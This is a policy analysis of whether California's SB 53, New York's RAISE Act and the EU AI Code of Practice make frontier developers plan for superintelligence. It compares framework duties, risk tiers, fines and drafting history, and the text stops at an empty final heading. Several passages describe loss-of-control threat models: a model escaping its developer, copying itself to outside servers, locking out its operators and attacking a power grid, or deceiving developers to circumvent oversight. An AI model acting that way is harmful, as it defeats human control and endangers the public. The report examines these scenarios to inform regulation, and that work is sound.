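# Do laws that require published frontier AI safety frameworks make developers plan for superintelligence?

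## What charge are these laws being asked to answer?

Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to ask the largest AI developers for safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how a developer assesses and reduces severe risks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the EU, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

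Some of the companies that write these frameworks say openly that they want to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Critics charge that these companies have no credible plan for keeping such a system safe. A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks might answer that charge, if writing a framework means planning for superintelligence. SB 53 never uses the word "superintelligence," but a law can impose duties that cover such systems without naming them.

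### The charge and the defence

The best-documented version of the charge comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks and has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The lowest marks were in "existential safety", a category that includes whether a company has published a credible, detailed strategy for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The institute wrote that the leading companies are advancing at unprecedented speed, yet "they lack credible plans to control it". David Krueger, a Montreal machine-learning professor on the panel, called the lack of progress towards such plans "scandalous"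 in a comment printed beside the grades.

The wording of the charge has barely changed in a year. In July 2025, a reviewer for an earlier edition found that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan", as The Guardian reported in *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025). That December, according to The Independent, the institute wrote that no company "has demonstrated a credible plan" against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Euronews (2025) reported the December edition's complaint in slightly more useful terms, saying that no company had a *testable* plan for keeping humans in control.

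People who work on AI safety have made the complaint too. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Hobbhahn argued that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher by 2027, and that models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

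The institute that issued the grades is an advocate. One of its seven graders, Sneha Revanur, leads the youth group Encode. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that group (as Encode Justice) among the bill's sponsors in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the evidence is mostly public documents. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so an F may reflect a company's silence, and the institute says it finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy. This matters less for laws about publication, because they should bring unpublished plans to light.

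A bigger difficulty is that the reviewers disagreed about what was missing. The institute reported that even its top three developers had "no explicit safety strategy", while one reviewer judged Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Whether Anthropic has an inadequate strategy or none depends on what counts as a plan.

Companies usually respond that nobody can yet write a good detailed plan, and rarely claim to have a finished one. When Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, it warned in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". In a later note, copied on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic argued that while research questions remain open, overly specific requirements are "unlikely to stand the test of time".

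Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest statement of the defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped devise safety frameworks in 2023 and now works on Anthropic's. He wrote in his own name, but he was defending a rewrite he had led. He argues that a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the developer has guessed the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it has guessed badly. In the second case, he says, staff meet the letter of a pointless rule, more useful safety work loses out, and people inside the company come to resent safety policies in general. He now thinks that binding commitments are "harder to get right than I'd thought".

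Karnofsky also said the frameworks were meant to press developers to prepare safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build common knowledge about the risks. He did not list planning for superintelligence, and to that extent the critics are faulting the frameworks for lacking something their designers never meant to include. That answers the criticism of the designers, but companies that intend to build superintelligence would still need a plan for it somewhere.

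### From voluntary frameworks to law

A safety framework works roughly as follows. The developer picks out capabilities that could lead to severe harm and describes, for each, one or more risk tiers. A risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk that calls for stated safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer then tests its models against the tiers and tightens security or restricts access as they are reached. One tier in Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, was a model that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ("Risk tier" is the EU Code's term. Companies mostly write "capability threshold" or something like it.)

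METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, has tracked how the practice spread. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve documents set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the developer would halt development.

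METR found that most of the documents cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Automated AI research is the closest most frameworks come to superintelligence. If each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, and capabilities could pass the human level faster than anyone can devise safeguards. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement.

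Legislators at first tried to go further than the voluntary documents. Critics of California's SB 1047 objected that it created new liability for harms caused by AI, required developers to build in a way to shut models down, and made cloud companies check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes as the lighter successor. According to the paper, SB 53 lets each company choose the standards and methods in its framework, then requires the company to follow what it has written.

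The Assembly committee made the same point in its analysis before the vote, writing that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". According to the analysis, legislators had tried to calm the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

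The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted with input from more than 1,400 participants and which was published in July 2025. The AI Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign the Code, but the European Commission presents signing as a simpler way to show compliance. When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Amendments in March 2026 settled the act's final form, with the same size thresholds as California's law. According to an Inc. Russia report on developers' plans for containing a runaway model, the act takes effect in January.

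| Instrument | Legal status | Who it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Binding state law | Large frontier developers: a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding state law, amended March 2026 | Large frontier developers, on the same two thresholds | January 2027 |
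| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; a route to compliance with binding AI Act duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

"Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 requires only frontier developers above its revenue threshold to publish a framework, though it puts some lighter duties on smaller ones.

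So the voluntary frameworks became a model for regulation, as their designers had hoped. It is less clear whether the resulting laws include a duty to plan for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's methodology suggests they may not. It singles out existential-risk strategy because the institute thinks proactive planning has become a pressing need, and it notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject.

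### What would count as a plan?

Three activities tend to travel under the word "framework", and much of the quarrel comes from running them together.

A developer can document its current practice by testing a model, writing up the results and publishing them on release, as SB 53 requires of large developers. Outsiders then learn a good deal about that model but nothing about its successors.

A developer can also make conditional commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first." In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Such promises look ahead, but they leave open when X will arrive and whether anyone is on course to have Y by then. Developers can also change them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy committed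 the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic revised that commitment in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers now read it as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

A planner, by contrast, starts with a system that does not exist yet, asks what would have to be ready before it does, and works back to what somebody must do this year. This doesn't require certainty about the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one outside attempt at such a plan, sets out a path on which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, with supporting papers on verification, security and alignment research. No single company could carry it out, because it depends on governments acting together, but it does have a goal and a date.

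Karnofsky's account shows how a company can have the second activity without the third. Anthropic numbers its sets of safeguards, and it worked hard to reach level 3. Its policy gave little detail on levels 4 and 5, which people generally took to imply protecting models from state-backed attackers. When staff turned to preparing for level 4, he writes, the goals were "daunting and abstract" and the earlier urgency had gone. Yet Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have protection from state-backed attackers in time without pausing or doing something close to it. He concludes that the old commitment was badly designed. The facts he gives fit that reading, but they also fit a critic's reading that Anthropic had a trigger and no plan.

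To distinguish the three activities, the following sections apply five tests to each law and each published framework. The tests are this report's own and do not come from any statute or regulator. The examples use a hypothetical developer that expects an AI system to be able to run its whole research programme without human staff by the end of 2028.

- *Reach.* Does the document cover systems more capable than any that exist? Example: it has a chapter on the 2028 system, and does not stop at the model now on sale.
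- *Measures.* Does it name measures for those systems? Example: "An independently built monitor checks every change the system makes to its successor's training." A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would fail.
- *Date.* Does it tie the work to a date or a forecast? Example: "The monitor must pass its trials by 30 June 2028, six months before we expect the system."
- *Consequence.* Does it say what happens if the measures are not ready? Example: "If the monitor fails, we do not start the training run."
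- *Outside judgement.* Does someone outside the company judge whether the plan is adequate? Example: a regulator's reviewers decide whether the monitor would be enough, and the chief executive cannot overrule them.

The last test requires more than a usual audit. An auditor may confirm that a company did everything it promised in its framework, but the company may still have promised too little. A company could also easily pass the first four tests by naming a useless measure, giving it a date and attaching a consequence that would not hurt it.

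A document can fail several of these tests and still do good. They measure only whether it is a plan for systems beyond today's, because critics say such a plan is missing. Karnofsky says pressure from Anthropic's framework made the company's models more resistant to certain kinds of misuse than they would otherwise have been. A published test result is also useful regardless of what follows.

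## What do the California and New York laws make a developer write?

Under SB 53, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The developer must address each subject but can choose what to write. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that amended the bill, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols".

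### The ten subjects

The second subject bears most on future systems. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A framework would normally use higher tiers to deal with systems more capable than any on sale, as Anthropic's levels 4 and 5 did, but the word "may" makes them optional. A developer could set only one threshold for each danger, a little above its newest model.

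Under the third heading, the developer describes how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments". The developer therefore builds a model and tests it before choosing mitigations to suit the results. It can prepare mitigations years ahead, but it can also describe its approach without ever doing so.

The fourth heading covers how a developer reviews assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively". The list also leaves out the decision to start a training run, which is when a company commits to building its next system. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

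The tenth heading covers internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". If AI systems come to do most AI research, they will do it inside the company before any release, so a developer would naturally describe its preparations for recursive self-improvement here. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so the public cannot demand to see them. The committee considered them "particularly important", since the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. But an assessment of internal use concerns a model that staff already use, so these confidential summaries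 also describe present systems.

The other six headings are standards and best practices, use of third parties, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance. In September 2025 the committee summed up the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that uses no outside evaluators could comply by saying so under the third-party heading.

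The developer must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. A company could delete its only commitment about advanced systems, explain that competitors had made no such promise, and still meet this duty. Outsiders would learn of the deletion and the company's reasons within 30 days.

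A developer may black out passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not expressly give any official the right to read it. A company could therefore put a serious plan for superintelligence in its framework and show the public little more of it than a note that material was removed.

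California also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Since the ban applies to statements, a developer that writes nothing about a risk will rarely break it.

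Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold that brings a company under the duty. The act counts a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, which is probably its most forceful provision. If a company's framework promised a pause before reaching some capability and the company did not pause, it would be breaking state law. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and it can withdraw it by publishing an amended framework.

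### Would the law cover a superintelligent system?

Whether these duties extend to superintelligence depends on a few definitions in the California act, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with computing power above the threshold. A superintelligent system would almost certainly qualify once someone had built it, unless its training method was so efficient that it stayed below the threshold. The state reviews its definitions every year partly because of that possibility.

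The past tense matters more, because a system that exists only in a research plan has not been trained and so, on a plain reading, is not yet a frontier model. A half-trained model probably does count. The act's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" the required computing power, which makes sense only if an unfinished model can be a frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists "development" and "storage" alongside use and deployment, so it would cover a disaster during training.

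The duty to have a framework probably covers a superintelligent model only once its training starts, and by then a planner would want most of the work done. A framework has to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which most naturally means models the developer has or is training, and the headings on thresholds and mitigations are written for a model that staff can test. There is a case for a broader reading. The act defines a framework as protocols to manage catastrophic risks, including those from a company's "development" of a frontier model, and a company that intends to develop a superintelligent model next year arguably faces such a risk today. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

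A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Foreseeability is easier to establish than materiality. In its analysis, the committee discussed the race to build human-level AI and noted that such a system could be given the task of creating its own successor. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as putting human-level AI perhaps "a few thousand days" away. A company that tells investors it is building superintelligence would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the risk. But a developer might accept that the system is coming and maintain that its safeguards will make the remaining risk immaterial. The developer makes that judgement itself when it writes the framework, and a court would review the judgement only if the Attorney General sued.

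The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Sudden loss of control fits this definition well, and the legislature named loss of control in the act's findings. Suppose a system copies itself to servers outside the company, locks out its operators and brings down a power grid, and hundreds die. The system has evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, and the deaths came from one event. Lawyers might argue over a system that escaped and did scattered damage for months, since the Attorney General could treat the escape as the incident while the developer counted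 each harm separately. The reporting rules are narrower than the definition of risk. If a model escapes and hurts nobody, its developer has a critical safety incident to report only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 almost certainly does not require a developer to mention gradual loss of human influence, the path to superintelligence that some people worry about most. Companies and public agencies could hand over hiring, investment, research and the drafting of policy to AI systems because the systems do it better, until after some years no group of people could take the decisions back. No model would have evaded anyone's control, since each did what its user wanted. None would have committed a crime or built a weapon, and no single incident would have caused the loss.

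Another gap is that lawful federal government activity does not count as a catastrophic risk, so a company's framework need not address dangers from lawful government use of its models. A further gap is that the duty to write a framework depends on the previous year's revenue. A well-funded company that sells nothing and intends superintelligence to be its first product would have to submit incident reports to the state, and a basic report when it released the model, but would not have to write a framework. The committee recorded similar objections to the revenue test from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models.

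### A framework in ten lines

The first section's hypothetical developer expects AI to run all its research by the end of 2028. It might publish the framework below, written with its next model in mind.

| Subject in section 22757.12 | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| 1. Standards | "We read new national and international standards each year and adopt those that suit our models." |
| 2. Thresholds | "Before release we test whether the model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack alone, or escape its test environment." |
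| 3. Mitigations | "If it can do any of these, we add filters and monitoring until our red team fails to misuse it." |
| 4. Review | "Our head of safety reviews the results before release and before more than 500 staff use the model." |
| 5. Third parties | "One outside laboratory repeats the biology tests." |
| 6. Updates | "We review this page every January. A version that scores 10% higher on our tests counts as substantially modified." |
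| 7. Security | "We encrypt model weights, and two people must approve any copy." |
| 8. Incidents | "An on-call team investigates within a day and notifies the state." |
| 9. Governance | "A compliance officer checks each quarter that staff follow this page." |
| 10. Internal use | "We log what the model does on our systems and look each week for attempts to disable monitoring." |

The page fails all five tests and is useless as a plan for the 2028 system. It covers no model after the next one and names no measure for such a model. Its only date is the annual review, and it sets no consequence for being unprepared in 2028. The outside laboratory checks one set of test results but has no role in deciding whether the company is ready.

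This framework might well still comply with SB 53, because it has a line for each heading and each line describes something the company does. The Attorney General could make two arguments against it. First, a framework must consist of "technical and organizational protocols", and a sentence about encryption is hardly a protocol. Second, the legislature found that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", so a court that construes the act liberally might expect more than a sentence per subject. The company would reply that the act doesn't require any particular length or detail, and that lawmakers removed such a requirement (discussed below). It is uncertain how a court would decide, so a cautious company would write more.

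None of the ten headings mentions later models, so to challenge the company's silence about them, the Attorney General would have to rely on the broad reading of "development" or on the ban on misleading statements. The second argument is plausible only if the company claims more than the page above does, for instance that its framework covers all the catastrophic risks it foresees, when its own forecasts show otherwise. If the state won only on the argument that the framework is too short, the company would have to publish a longer document about the same model.

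### What the drafts had and lost

The amended bill that the committee reprinted in July 2025 required more of developers than the enacted law does. Developers would have had to describe "in specific detail", in what was then called a "safety and security protocol", their thresholds, how they would tell whether a model had reached each one, and "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained". That comes close to requiring the if-then commitments that companies had until then made voluntarily. The enacted law requires a developer to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations", but the developer does not have to match an action to a threshold in advance.

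Another of the July amendments would have made a model's first crossing of a threshold a critical safety incident in itself. The developer would have had 15 days to report it to the Attorney General, so the state would have known when a model reached a danger level the company had defined, even if the company never released the model. Developers would also have had to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and whether they could promptly shut down copies of their models, and to publish their internal-use assessments on a schedule specified in days. Harm could have come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The words "course of conduct" might have covered a long series of AI-run thefts that added up to $1 billion, but they would not have covered a lawful and willing handover of decisions to machines.

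Under the drafts, an independent auditor would also have reported each year from 2030 on whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and on any part too unclear for compliance to be judged. A ten-line framework could have been faulted as unclear. But the auditor would not have been asked whether the protocol was good enough, so the audit would still have failed the test of outside judgement. Critics had objected that there were too few qualified auditors, and the four-year delay was meant to give the profession time to grow. The same worry arose over AB 1405, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills on AI auditing.

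By September the bill had lost both the audits and the phrase "specific detail". In a letter that the committee printed, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked lawmakers for changing the level of detail, which suggests that lawmakers removed the words deliberately. The groups still called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They had a point about the drafting, because the July version had capped the fine for a harmless and unknowing violation at $10,000 and allowed 30 days to fix a first one. The final text sets one maximum for all violations and leaves the Attorney General and the courts to scale the penalty by severity.

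While some changes weakened the bill, others strengthened it. The later text added the yearly review, the heading on internal governance, and the review of safeguards before extensive internal use. It also required developers to "comply with" their frameworks as well as "write, implement" and publish them, and it expressly allowed fines for developers that breach their own frameworks.

The sponsors never presented the bill as a planning law. Secure AI Project, one of three sponsoring groups, argued in a letter printed by the committee that companies were managing these risks without any obligation to inform the public. It said the bill would carry out four recommendations from the governor's expert group: openness about how developers manage risk, openness about tests before release, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. The four recommendations do not include planning for later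 systems. In a letter of support that the committee printed in September, Anthropic wrote that the requirements formalised practices it and other companies already followed, and that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete.

That is a good argument for a legal minimum. Developers can cut back or drop voluntary frameworks, but SB 53 makes it illegal to drop them and makes any cuts public. But a minimum set at existing practice doesn't make developers add what that practice lacked. Law firms have read the duties in much the same way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to check whether their current governance documents can satisfy New York's version.

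The sponsors' case is weaker on verification. A press release on the California State Senate website presents the bill as drawing on the expert group's principle of "trust, but verify". In July the committee had argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight, and concluded that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification". Two months later the bill still required developers to publish, but it no longer required the verification that, by the committee's reasoning, outsiders would need to rely on what was published.

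### New York's version

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ten subjects and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The conclusions about sudden and gradual loss of control therefore apply in New York too. The table compares California's act with both New York texts, using AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) for the earlier one.

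| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the document | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | "Describes in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects |
| Risk-based limit on deployment | None | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
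| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General and the state's emergency-services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

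The difference between "approaches" and "handles" matters slightly, because a company can describe how it approaches a problem it has not dealt with, but would find it harder to describe how it handles one. New York's requirement to write "in detail" matters more, and restores much of what California took out. The ten-line framework would probably fail in New York. Its author would have to explain what the red team does, how the filters work and who approves a copy of the weights, though all of that detail would still concern the next model.

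New York also gives its officials more control over reports on internal use. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it need only name a reasonable one. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York. The requirement is more like registration than licensing, because the form covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

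The 2025 text barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused by way of a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed on its own. Deploying a model included using it internally as well as releasing it. The exceptions covered training or developing "the frontier model" and evaluating that model "or other frontier models". Because only the exception for evaluation mentioned other models, a company that used one model to build its successor was arguably deploying it, and would have had to stop if the risk was unreasonable. No other provision in either state's bills came as close to regulating recursive self-improvement.

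The earlier text also required a developer to describe in detail how it would test whether anyone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such requirement. The earlier text banned knowing and materially misleading *omissions* from the published documents, so the hypothetical developer might have had to explain why its framework stopped two years short of its own forecast. It also let the Attorney General seek a court order to stop a violation, whereas the amended act provides for fines.

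The 2025 limit would have met the five tests only in part. It would have imposed a consequence, because an unready company could not lawfully have gone ahead. It would also have provided some outside judgement, since a court could have decided whether protections were "reasonable" and a risk "unreasonable", but only after the state had sued. It set no date and required no measures for systems that did not yet exist. A company could have complied without any plan, by trusting that its next model would be safe enough. But a company that expected to need strong safeguards by 2028 would have had a reason to start early, because otherwise it risked finishing a model that it could not lawfully use.

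New York's 2025 act did not require an annual independent audit, although Cooley writes that it did and that the amendments removed the requirement. The amending act identifies the text it replaces as Assembly bill 6453-B, which has no audit clause. Cooley may have been describing an earlier print of the bill.

Unlike California's law, New York's lets a new office add requirements without returning to the legislature. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would promote safety and transparency. The listed examples include information after an incident, the delivery of frameworks to the office, and "sharing plans and protocols", which could mean either sharing one's plans or having plans for sharing. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, the office could plausibly require each large developer to report when it expects AI systems to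 take over its research and what it has prepared for that date. The report would put on record how far the developer's planning goes, what measures it includes and what date it assumes. The office could not use this power to reject a poor answer or stop a training run, and a developer with nothing prepared could comply by saying so. Anything stronger would need new legislation, and the office must send the legislature recommended changes every year from 2028.

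## What does the EU Code ask about models that do not exist yet?

The EU Code, unlike either state law, asks developers to say when they expect their models to become more dangerous. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and to describe the safeguards such a model would need. It also agrees to hold a model back if the risks are unacceptable. But signing is voluntary, and the estimate only has to cover the next tier.

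### How a voluntary code gets its force

The AI Act imposes the binding duties on "providers", the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main provision, which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and mitigate the risks of developing, selling and using it, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Article 55 doesn't mention forecasts, risk tiers or safety frameworks. Those come from the Code, which the European Commission says "does not impose obligations" of its own.

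The Code still matters to companies that do not sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, and a provider that doesn't follow it must show "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider might do this through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's, and may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. So a company that had not signed and made no forecasts would probably have to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, what it does instead. It could reply that Article 55 does not mention forecasts, which is a decent argument because the Commission says the Code does not go beyond the Act.

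Article 56 of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the Union. Even if the Commission did this for the Code, Article 55 would let providers comply by other means.

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories are small firms, and a firm that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk does not have to sign the safety chapter. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek was on the list. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the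 AI Act".

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for infringing the Act, refusing information or access to a model, and ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested. It does not list breaking the Code as a ground, although the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. To fine a signatory for skipping its forecast, the Commission would have to argue that the company had breached Article 55 by failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. SB 53, by contrast, makes it a violation for a developer to ignore its own framework.

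Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to add mitigations if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. An evaluation requires an existing model, so these powers are of little use against a company that is unprepared for a system it has not built yet.

More promisingly, Article 93 also lets the Commission bind a provider to an offer it makes during a formal dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk. For example, the Commission could hold a company to a promise to finish a safeguard before training a more capable model, but the company would have to offer this first.

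The AI Office prefers to discuss a provider's practices with the provider, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, before using formal powers. The European Commission wrote that "nothing changes in August" in this respect.

### What a signatory writes about later models

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the EU Code in full. The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures. Several measures concern future developments, over different periods.

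| Measure | What the signatory does | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Describes planned processes and the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | One tier |
| 1.3 | Checks whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop and use its models | 12 months |
| 3.5 | Gathers information for the estimates from models on the market | No set period |
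| 4.1 | Defines at least one tier that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin | One tier |
| 4.2 | Acts before going ahead if the risks are unacceptable or soon will be | "Soon" |
| 7.3 | Tells the AI Office how it intends to develop the model further, and with what new safeguards | Six months |

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached. Higher tiers are optional under SB 53, but the Code makes tiers compulsory for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

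Measure 1.1 then requires the signatory to describe, at a high level, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. California's legislators included a similar requirement in their July 2025 draft but later removed it. The Code does not ask for engineering detail, but a reader of the full framework should at least be able to see which safeguards the company thinks it will need at the next tier.

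For each risk with tiers, the signatory must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its "existing models" has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The signatory must justify it by setting out its assumptions and uncertainties. On a natural reading, "existing models" includes models the signatory has not released. A signatory with an unreleased tier-3 model should therefore be forecasting when it will reach tier 4, even if its released models have reached only tier 2.

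Under Measure 3.5, signatories must use their "best efforts" to collect information that would improve these estimates, such as by studying how customers use a model or how outsiders get around its restrictions. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model they have found safe. Officials and signatories discussed this monitoring on 17 July, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The duty begins when a model goes on the market, but the best evidence about the next tier will often come from a newer model that only staff can use.

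Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its whole framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. The company must do this sooner if, for example, it is about to change its development methods in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most research to AI systems could well be such a change.

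The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. The ten-line framework that might pass in California would not meet this standard. If one large developer wrote a serious plan for superintelligence, the AI Office could argue that its competitors' frameworks were no longer state-of-the-art. Nobody knows whether the Commission would press that argument, or whether a court would accept it.

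### Deciding whether to go ahead

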